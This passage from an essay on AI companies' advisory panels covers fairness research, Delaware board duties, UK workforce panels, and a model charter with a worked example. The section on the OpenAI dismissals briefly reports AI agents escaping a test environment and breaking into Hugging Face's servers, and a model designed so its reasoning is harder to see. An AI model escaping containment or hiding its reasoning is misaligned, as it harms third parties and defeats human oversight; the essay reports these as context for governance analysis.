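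Consultation can also raise hopes. Hildreth, Moore and Blader connected voice with overconfidence, the idea being that people who have a say come to expect the result they want. A company could limit later disappointment by telling its advisers at the outset which decisions are still open. OpenAI was fairly clear with its well-being council, writing that the company remained responsible for its decisions. But a general warning doesn't tell members whether a particular plan can still change.

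The larger finding holds despite the frustration effect. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed 45 studies and found that fair procedure typically matters most when people dislike the result. It also noted that satisfaction with a decision depends more on whether the result is fair, while opinions of the institution depend more on whether the procedure is fair. Advisers who lose an argument after a proper hearing may still think the decision was wrong without thinking worse of the company.

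That tolerance probably has limits on a standing panel, which may advise for years, whereas most of these experiments involve a single decision. Folger argued that people judge a procedure by the results it typically produces. An adviser can infer little from one rejection about whether the company listens, but ten in a row suggest that it doesn't. In experiments that MacCoun describes, voice also mattered less to people who already knew whether an authority was trustworthy. New advisers may take an invitation as a good sign, but by their third year they can judge the company by its record.

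### Why advisers and outsiders can disagree

Unlike a panel's members, the people it supposedly represents may never have met the company, and they usually learn of the panel's advice second-hand, if at all. Most of the research is about people who speak for themselves, and it is unclear whether hearing one person does much to build trust among the thousands who share that person's background.

In a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, *Action or opportunity* tested whether the benefit of having a voice comes from speaking or from having the chance to speak. Only the chance predicted how fair the students thought the procedure was. This is partial evidence that a community might value an open channel to a company even if few of its members use it. But a seat for one person picked by the company gives nobody else that chance. The public sessions that OpenAI's nonprofit commission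 held in 2025 offered more people a chance to speak than any of the standing panels did.

Even so, the sessions didn't satisfy the leading campaigners who took part, and several findings in MacCoun's review suggest why. In studies of American and Japanese workplaces, people cared more about respectful treatment in conflicts within their group and more about getting a good result in conflicts with other groups. Advisers who meet a company's staff every few months may come to see themselves as something like colleagues. Campaigners who see the company as an opponent have less reason to care how politely it listens and will judge it by what it does.

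Strong moral convictions have a similar effect. In one study, they predicted whether people accepted decisions by the Supreme Court or a legislature better than views on procedural fairness did. This helps explain why better procedures would hardly have won over the employees who rejected Google's council in 2019. Campaigners also talk to one another. If Folger was right about peers, a consultation that changes nothing is especially unlikely to satisfy an organised coalition whose members all consider the decision unjust.

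Culture also affects how much being heard matters. It matters more to people who dislike aloof authority, and they are more common in the United States and Germany than in China or Mexico. A panel designed to reassure Americans might therefore do less to reassure a company's users elsewhere.

A company can thus have satisfied advisers and angry outsiders at the same time, with both reacting reasonably to what they have seen. The advisers' satisfaction is some evidence that the company treats them well, but much weaker evidence of how it treats the people they are supposed to represent.

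### What the public makes of experts

Most members of the public have no contact with a panel and may not know that it exists. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) studied people in this position. The researchers showed 93 American Facebook users real posts that might have broken the company's rules, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up. The posts came from a set of nine on which a separate group of users had disagreed sharply. Each participant saw four decisions, one attributed to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of Facebook users. In fact, the researchers had assigned the decisions at random.

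Participants then answered five questions about each decision, such as whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using it. The answers added up to a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points. Pan and colleagues had expected the jury to beat the experts because it was more democratic, but the reverse happened:

| Comparison | Difference in legitimacy score | Statistically significant? |
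|---|---|---|
| Experts above algorithm | 1.8 points | Yes |
| Experts above jury | 1.7 points | Yes |
| Experts above contractor | 1.0 point | No |
| Strongest agreement with the decision above strongest disagreement | About 7.4 points | Yes |

Whether people agreed with a decision mattered about four times as much as whether experts or an algorithm had supposedly made it. Agreement alone explained 27% of the variation in scores. Moving one step up the five-point agreement scale raised scores about as much as replacing the algorithm with experts.

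The expert panel also did little to make people more willing to accept decisions they disagreed with. If it had, agreement with the decision should have mattered less when the experts decided. Pan and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind between the four processes. This seems to differ from the studies of litigants and employees, for whom fair procedure mattered most after a bad result. But those people had taken part in the procedure, whereas the Facebook users had only read a short description of it.

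Participants liked the experts mainly for their knowledge. Of the 38 who called the panel the most trustworthy process, half mentioned its training and expertise. Only 8% of those who considered the panel the most impartial process cited its independence from Facebook. A few people were more suspicious, and one asked, "what are the experts experts in?"

With 93 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage over contractors, and the sample was better educated than the American public. The study's panels also made decisions, as Meta's Oversight Board does, instead of giving advice. People might give a company less credit for consulting experts it can ignore, or they might not notice the difference. The study still suggests that a panel will rarely make an unpopular decision acceptable, such as putting armed drones in schools.

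### Why a cheap panel is weak evidence

When a company sets up a panel, what the public can infer about the company depends on how likely an irresponsible company would have been to do the same. If a panel costs little and brings good publicity, a company engaged in ethics washing will want one too.

Having a panel is weak evidence that a company is responsible if irresponsible companies are almost as likely to set one up. Suppose there are 100 responsible companies and 100 irresponsible ones, and that 90 of the responsible companies and 80 of the others have panels. Of the 170 companies with panels, 90 are responsible, or 53%. Learning that a company has a panel therefore raises the chance that it is responsible only from 50% to 53%.

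Now suppose the panel must be free to publish whatever it finds, and 90 of the responsible companies still accept one but only 20 of the others do. Responsible companies then have 90 of the 110 panels, or 82%. The table adds a less favourable case, in which cautious lawyers persuade many responsible companies to refuse as well. All the figures are invented.

| Type of panel | Responsible companies that accept it | Other companies that accept it | Chance that a company with one is responsible | Chance that a company without one is responsible |
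|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any panel | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Free to publish | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Free to publish, with many responsible companies refusing | 50% | 20% | 71% | 38% |

In the third case, a panel that is free to publish is still fairly good evidence in a company's favor, but the lack of one becomes much weaker evidence against it. Outsiders should be slow to condemn a company for lacking such a panel unless they know that responsible companies usually have one.

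An advisory panel is better evidence of a company's good intentions when it creates risks that would be greater for a company with something to hide. Spending is a poor test, because a rich company can afford a panel whether or not it means to listen. DeepMind spent far less on its health reviewers than Meta has on its Oversight Board, but it let them read its contracts and publish their criticism, which would have been dangerous for a company that was misusing patients' records. That openness was probably better evidence of good intentions than Meta's spending, though only for the people then in charge. Patients could not tell from it how Google would behave after it took over the work.

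Outsiders can learn more from how a company responds to unwelcome advice than from its decision to set up a panel. To continue the invented example, suppose that 60% of responsible companies with an ordinary panel would follow a costly recommendation, compared with 20% of the others. Then 54 of the 90 responsible companies would follow it, as would 16 of the other 80. A company that followed the advice would therefore have a 54 in 70 chance, or 77%, of being responsible. A weak panel with a good public record can be almost as reassuring as one with strong rights and no record yet.

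All this assumes that people pay attention to a panel's rights and record. The Facebook users in the experiment seldom mentioned independence, although it is much of what makes a panel informative. A company that wanted to gain trust as easily as possible might do better to recruit impressive experts than to let them publish.

### Trust and deserved trust

One objection to using panels to build trust is that the trust may be undeserved. Trusting a company means relying on it to behave well without checking everything it does, and that trust is deserved if the company does behave well. A panel that makes people trust an irresponsible company does harm, because they stop looking for problems they might otherwise have found. On this view, companies and their advisers should aim for deserved trust, not just more trust.

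Researchers on procedural fairness have worried for decades that a show of fairness can distract people from an unfair result. Some critics revived the Marxist term "false consciousness" to describe this. MacCoun tells of a settlement conference at which the lawyers had agreed on terms, but one feared that his client would refuse them unless she had a hearing. The judge put on a robe and let her testify from the witness chair in an otherwise empty courtroom, and she then accepted the settlement. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

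The settlement may have been a good one, and the plaintiff may have valued the hearing for its own sake. It can be condescending to tell people that they are wrong to feel fairly treated. Fair procedures also help people with different interests live together, since nobody wins every argument. But the plaintiff had no way of knowing that her testimony would not affect the terms, and she might have felt differently if she had known.

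MacCoun proposed comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it really works, which allows researchers to study the problem without first settling which results are just. For an advisory panel, a researcher could ask members whether the company usually decides before or after hearing from them, then check their answers against dated internal documents. If members believe they are shaping decisions that management has already made, their trust is misplaced, even if the decisions are good.

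A panel can also serve the public by lowering trust, when this gives people a more accurate picture of the company. Axon lost credibility when its advisers resigned, but people who had assumed the panel was restraining the company learned that Axon had not properly consulted the panel on drones in schools.

Readers may also punish companies for allowing honest criticism, as the press coverage of DeepMind's health panel showed. The panel's security audit listed known faults in DeepMind's software, but that was not evidence that Microsoft's software was safer, because Microsoft had declined a similar audit and there was no list of its faults to compare.

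## How a panel can be connected to the board of directors

OpenAI's nonprofit commission reported to the board of directors, whereas Axon's panel dealt mainly with the chief executive and OpenAI's well-being council with product teams. Whom a panel reports to affects how easily management can soften or suppress its objections. It may also have legal consequences, because directors have duties that product managers don't, and a warning that directors have read could be used as evidence against them.

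### Directors and their advisers

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places a company's business under the management or direction of its board. Directors may take advice from anyone, but they can't simply hand their advisers the duty to manage. They can delegate many decisions to a board committee, but only directors may sit on one, so a panel of outsiders can't become one.

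A company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, can give some of the board's powers and duties to other people. A company could in principle use it to give a panel control over certain releases. The panel's members would probably take on some of a director's duties along with that power, and many part-time advisers would refuse to serve on those terms.

Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Under the business judgment rule, courts usually defer to directors who have acted loyally and carefully, even if their decision turns out badly. The rule leaves directors free to reject a panel's advice for almost any honest business reason.

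Delaware law gives directors extra protection when they follow advice if they rely on it in good faith, they reasonably believe that the matter is within the adviser's professional or expert competence, and the company chose the adviser with reasonable care. Unlike directors in Australia, they don't have to investigate the advice independently. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) quotes a well-known ruling that entitles a board to "good faith, not blind reliance".

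Suppose OpenAI's directors had approved the parental controls because the psychologists on the well-being council recommended them. If the controls later proved badly designed, the directors would have a good defence. Their defence would be much weaker if they had relied on the same psychologists for the age software's error rate, which is a question for engineers.

The rule also covers some advisers more clearly than others. Someone from a heavily policed neighbourhood may know things about policing that no engineer does, but a court might not regard this knowledge as professional or expert competence. Directors who think mainly about their own protection therefore have a reason to prefer advisers with credentials to people affected by a product.

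### Does written advice have legal force?

One argument for having a panel report to the board is that its written advice gains legal force once directors have received it. The best support comes from the Caremark line of cases, named after a 1996 Delaware decision. These cases require directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, and to respond to what they learn from it.

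The leading recent case on director oversight is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). After a lethal outbreak of listeria at Blue Bell Creameries, a shareholder sued the directors for failing to monitor food safety, and Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Management had known of the problem, but "this information never made its way to the board" (quoted in Lockwood and Bartholomew, 2019, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation*). The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company whose only product was ice cream.

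Directors are less likely to miss a panel's warnings if the panel reports to them. If OpenAI's well-being council had sent the board a written warning in January 2026 that erotic chats could endanger isolated users, no director could later have claimed not to know. Under the actual arrangement, the managers who heard the warning might not have passed it on to the board.

Knowing about a panel's warning does not by itself make directors liable for ignoring it. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that plaintiffs have to show bad faith, for example that directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored obvious red flags. A board that reads a panel's objection, discusses it and records its reasons for going ahead has done almost the opposite. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats the courts'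 description of Caremark as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Skadden, which published Lockwood and Bartholomew's article, reports that a lower court rejected another such claim about six weeks after the Blue Bell ruling.

The Blue Bell ruling also left open which risks count as mission critical, as McLaughlin and McGovern (2020) point out. They describe these as compliance risks, and food safety is closely regulated. A panel's warning that a model might break computer-crime laws would fit the precedent fairly well, and much better than a warning, even a correct one, that a lawful product might make people lonely.

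### What public benefit corporations add

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider the interests of employees, users or the public only as a means of benefiting stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI's operating company, must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. A panel's advice is therefore relevant to their decisions even when following it would cost money.

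A ruling in July 2026 shows how that might matter in court. MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, urgently needed cash. Two lenders offered it on terms that would raise their share of the company from about 25% to 85%. Other shareholders sued the three directors who had approved the deal, alleging that they had not searched hard enough for a better one. Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P*, dismissed the case.

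The law protects a director of a public benefit corporation whose decision on how to balance three required interests is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Cook, the judge, reasoned that "informed" covers all three interests. The shareholders had challenged only the search for a better price, which concerns just one of them. They had not alleged that the directors failed to learn how the deal would affect students or the company's public purpose.

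A panel can inform directors about the people their decisions affect. If directors at an AI company approved a companion app for teenagers without asking how it might harm them, a shareholder could argue that they were uninformed about the people affected. An unread report from the company's own panel would strengthen that argument. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) advises boards to record how they weighed all three interests. The law firm expects well-resourced investors to demand the minutes before they sue.

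The same report could also protect directors who read and rejected it, because it would help show that they had informed themselves. Shareholders challenging an ordinary business decision would have to show gross negligence, which Delaware courts treat as close to recklessness. Few boards that had met the panel and debated its objections would be found grossly negligent.

The people a panel is supposed to speak for can't enforce the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Under it, directors owe them no duty merely because the company's conduct affects them. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing requirement, and they need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's share offering therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. At OpenAI, which remains unlisted, 2% of the shares would be worth billions of dollars.

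OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety. The California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025) records an agreement under which the operating company's certificate requires them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A panel that warned of a safety problem could point out that directors may not reject its advice because of lost revenue, although they could still disagree about the danger or find other reasons.

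Written advice gains some legal weight when it reaches the board, but only as evidence. Directors don't have to agree with it, and it helps them if they handle it properly. In practice, company lawyers will most likely want directors to read the advice and answer it. The lawyers may also encourage management to ask for advice orally, so a panel that wants directors to read and answer its advice needs the right to put it in writing.

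### Whom the panel should report to

Schuett and colleagues recommend a direct channel to the board of directors, ideally to a committee responsible for risk. They also note that it will achieve little if the directors don't understand the risks or care mainly about profit. Each of the usual reporting lines makes some things easier for a panel and others harder:

| The panel reports to | What it gains | What it loses |
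|---|---|---|
| A product team | Early drafts, test results and daily contact with engineers | The team can filter criticism of its own work, and usually can't cancel the product |
| The chief executive | Someone who can change the plan the same day | Its advice depends on one person's attention and goodwill |
| A committee of the board | People who can overrule the chief executive and have a duty to keep themselves informed | Detail and speed, because directors meet less often and learn of plans later |

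Reporting to a product team works well for advice the team has little reason to resist, such as how to word an alert to parents. Advice against launching the product is better given to the chief executive, but this works only while the panel and the chief executive have a good relationship. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, attended its panel's meetings for years, but the members had nobody else to turn to when he decided to announce the drones.

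A board committee, which sounds the most independent of the three, may still depend on management. Directors who hear from a panel twice a year may know less about a product than the panel does, and may ask the chief executive what to make of the advice. The obvious remedy is to let members work with engineers throughout a project, then send their written advice to management and the committee at the same time, so that nobody can edit it on the way. Schuett and colleagues suggest liaisons, panel members who sit in on project meetings or directors' meetings, which would help with both access and reporting.

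OpenAI already has a suitable committee for its advisers to report to. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair isn't a director of the operating company but can observe its board meetings. If OpenAI's advisers could write to this committee, their objections would reach people with the authority to stop a launch.

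### How British companies hear from employees

Britain has tried several ways of connecting employees to company boards on a much larger scale. In 2016 Theresa May, campaigning to become prime minister, promised to put employees on boards. The UK Corporate Governance Code introduced a milder provision from 2019, under which listed companies were to use one or more of three methods: a director from the workforce, a formal advisory panel of employees, or an existing outside director responsible for hearing employees' views. Companies could also use a different method if they explained why it worked.

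Rees and Briône (2021), in *Workforce Engagement Report*, examined how 280 of the largest listed employers had responded:

| Response to the Code | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an outside director the task | 112 | 40% |
| Set up an advisory panel | 33 | 12% |
| Did both | 45 | 16% |
| Appointed a worker as a director | 1 | Under 1% |
| Kept existing arrangements or chose an alternative | 89 | 32% |

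When free to choose, companies almost always avoided the option that would give an employee a vote. Four other companies had worker directors before the Code changed. However, companies that set up panels often saw the need to connect them to the board, since 45 of the 78 new panels (58%) came with a designated director.

Some panels passed their views to the board through a senior executive, which gave management a chance to filter those views. Workers elected the members of some panels, but managers more often appointed them. Some directors with no panel held focus groups, while others analysed a staff survey or seemed unsure what their job was. Directors who had no regular contact with workers had little to tell the board.

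Rees and Briône found that most boards, about two-thirds according to Board Agenda, had chosen their method without consulting employees. Most companies also reported little about what the arrangements had changed. Rees and Briône recommended giving workers a say in choosing their representatives, letting both sides put subjects on the agenda and telling employees what happened to their ideas. In *Workforce engagement lies at the heart of good corporate governance* (2021), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which publishes the Code, added that representatives need proper support.

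This evidence is early, since the study covered the first full year of reports under the new rules. Employees also differ from outside experts because they know the company from the inside and depend on it for their living. But a panel of either kind has the same problem if it talks to someone who may not tell the board. The few worker directors in the study took a full part in discussions and kept confidential information to themselves, which is encouraging.

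The 2024 version of the Code keeps the same three options, according to CorpGro Newspad's *Comply or Add Value*. The FRC (2025) covered 100 companies in its last review under the old version, and found that those departing from the Code increasingly gave clear and specific explanations. That finding covers the whole Code, so it is weak evidence about employee panels, but it suggests that companies can learn to give proper reasons when a regulator regularly reads them. An AI developer's panel has no such regulator to support it, and would have to publish poor replies itself.

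### Sensitive information and the dismissals at OpenAI

Any outside reviewer needs employees who are willing to talk. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, including in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

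Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

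OpenAI denied this. In a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety groups. The BBC also understood that safety concerns were not the reason for the firings, according to its report carried by KBC as *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling 'sensitive information'*.

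Later details made the dispute look more complicated. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Some of the messages were reportedly set to disappear. The inquiry began after a September article about a new model whose design was said to make its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The researchers deny breaking any rules.

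Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. The company has good reasons to protect its designs, which competitors and foreign governments would like to have, and disappearing messages make it hard to prove that a conversation was harmless. But the dismissals can discourage other employees even if OpenAI is right. An engineer who reads that a colleague lost his job partly over conversations with an invited investigator may tell the next investigator as little as possible.

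The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's directors and several of its safety bodies, and warned that the affair had discouraged open disagreement. Schuett and colleagues had suggested that an ethics board could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers, partly because its contract with the company would make confidentiality less of a problem. The OpenAI case suggests that a contract is not enough. Employees also need to know exactly what they may tell the outsiders, through what channel, and who decides in doubtful cases.

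A workable rule would let staff answer any question from a panel member through a recorded channel, and protect them from punishment for honest answers given there. A short list could exclude the most dangerous material, such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The panel could appeal to the board committee if management interpreted the list too broadly. Panel members would have to keep designs secret but would be free to disclose their own recommendations.

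### Auditors and advisers

OpenAI said in its October statement that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since also promised the White House that by 31 December 2026 each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance with the voluntary accord by 31 January 2027.

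An auditor checks whether a company meets a standard, whereas an adviser can question the standard itself. If there had been a limit of, say, 1% on the share of minors whom ChatGPT's age software mistook for adults, an auditor could have tested the software and reported that it exceeded the limit. OpenAI also had to judge whether to offer erotic chats at all, even with an error rate of 1%, and the well-being council could contribute to that judgement.

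An advisory panel and an auditor work better together. Advisers often have to trust the company's figures, which an auditor could check. Auditors may measure whatever is easiest, and a panel could suggest what to measure instead. If both reported to the same board committee, the directors could see when management had passed an audit by choosing an undemanding standard. However, the company hires and pays the auditor, so auditors have some of the same independence problems as advisers. The White House statement also does not require the auditors' findings to be published.

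### Should a panel be able to stop a launch?

The first argument for keeping panels advisory is that it leaves the directors clearly responsible for release decisions. If a panel could veto a release, directors might approve a doubtful product, assuming the panel would catch any problem, and the panel might assume the directors had already checked. If something went wrong, each could blame the other.

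Managers may also speak more freely to people who can't block them. Axon showed unannounced products to its panel, and might have shown fewer if the panel had held a veto. A veto would also give the company a strong reason to choose agreeable members. And because panel members work part-time and meet only a few times a year, waiting for their approval would delay routine releases and urgent security fixes.

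These are good arguments against a veto over everything, but much weaker ones against a right to impose a short delay in a few serious cases. A delay leaves responsibility with the directors but gives them time to hear an objection before the company commits itself in public. Even two weeks would have helped Axon's panel in June 2022. A delay does hurt a company racing a competitor, but mainly if the company consults its panel late.

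A veto would protect the public better if the directors were the problem. It would also give the final say to unelected people who can be wrong. Axon's panel voted eight to four against a police trial that the minority thought might save lives, and with a veto, those eight votes would have blocked it.

Schuett and colleagues mention a compromise in which directors can override a binding decision if their majority is at least as large as the panel's. Suppose a panel of nine votes eight to one, or 89%, against a release. A board of seven would have to be unanimous to override it, because six votes would be only 86%. If the panel had split five to four, or 56%, four directors would be enough, at 57%. The rule best protects objections that nearly all panel members share, but it also gives members a reason to hide their disagreements.

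A seat on the board gives the panel's director information and a vote. But a director must act for the company and its stockholders, or balance the interests that a public benefit corporation has to weigh, and can't simply carry out the panel's wishes. One vote on a seven-member board also rarely decides the outcome. Delaware law allows a company's certificate of incorporation to give some directors more or fewer votes than others on particular matters, so a company could give the panel's director extra votes on safety matters, though few boards are likely to agree to that.

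For most companies, the best compromise is probably to let the panel delay a decision and appeal to the board. These rights add little to the panel's formal power, but they remove the two easiest ways to avoid its advice, which are asking for it too late and leaving someone junior to reject it.

### A model charter at work

The short charter below combines these ideas. Its deadlines are counted from the notice and are shorter than the 60 days Meta allows itself for replies, because advice on a launch soon goes out of date.

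| Day | What the charter requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | Management notifies the panel of any product for children, patients or other vulnerable people, at least 45 days before launch and before any announcement |
| 4 | Management hands over its test results and risk assessments, with a list of anything it is withholding and why |
| 15 | The panel sends numbered recommendations, with the vote and any dissent, to management and the board's safety committee |
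| 25 | Management accepts or rejects each recommendation in writing, with reasons |
| 27 | Two-thirds of the panel can appeal a rejection, which blocks the launch until the committee decides |
| 41 | The committee must have decided any appeal |
| 60 days after launch or cancellation | The panel publishes its advice, the reply and the committee's decision, leaving out only listed secrets |

Employees may answer the panel's questions through a recorded channel without fear of punishment. Urgent security fixes are exempt. Only the board of directors can change the charter or close the panel, and it must give six months' public notice.

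A hypothetical company plans to sell an AI service for older people who live alone. The software phones each customer every morning, chats for a few minutes and alerts a relative if the person seems to be in trouble. The company expects 50,000 customers. On day 1 the head of the product notifies the nine-member panel.

The documents arrive on day 4, and a summary describes the alerts as 94% reliable. The company withholds the model's design and the name of a hospital partner, and lists both as withheld. On day 8 two members question an engineer, who explains that the software missed 12 of 200 staged emergencies. Most of the 12 involved people who spoke normally but described stroke symptoms.

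The panel calculates that if one customer in a hundred has an emergency during a call each year, there will be 500 emergencies and the software will miss about 30. On day 15, the panel votes seven to two that the company should not offer alerts until the software misses no more than 2 emergencies in 200, which would reduce the 30 to about five. The majority fears that relatives will stop phoning once they believe the software is monitoring the customer. The two dissenters reply that many customers have nobody phoning them now, and that the service would catch the other 470 emergencies. The panel also unanimously recommends that each call begin by telling the customer that the voice is a machine.

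On day 25 management accepts the recommendation about the machine's voice but rejects the one about alerts, because the improvement would take four months. It offers to print a warning on the contract instead. On day 27 the same seven members appeal, one more than required, and the company can't launch or announce the service while the committee considers the appeal.

The committee meets on day 36 and hears from the panel's chair, a dissenter and the head of the product. It decides that the calls can start on time without alerts, which the company will add once the software passes the test. The panel itself estimates that customers will go without about 157 useful alerts in those four months, so a reasonable director could have voted the other way. The minutes record this figure and the reasons for the decision. The service launches on day 46 as planned, and the panel publishes the whole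 exchange on day 106.

The appeal did not delay the launch because management notified the panel early. If management had waited until day 30 of its own schedule, the charter would have delayed the launch by about a month. Managers who had experienced such a delay would probably give earlier notice the next time.

Management could still cheat by claiming that a service was for the general public and not for vulnerable people. Giving the panel a monthly list of planned launches would make this harder. The directors could also ignore the charter, as Axon ignored its promise to consult. The right of delay would be much harder to evade if it were in the certificate of incorporation instead of a company policy, but most companies would want to try the charter for a year or two first. The six months' notice would not have saved DeepMind's health panel, but the reviewers could have used the time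 to question Google about what would replace it.
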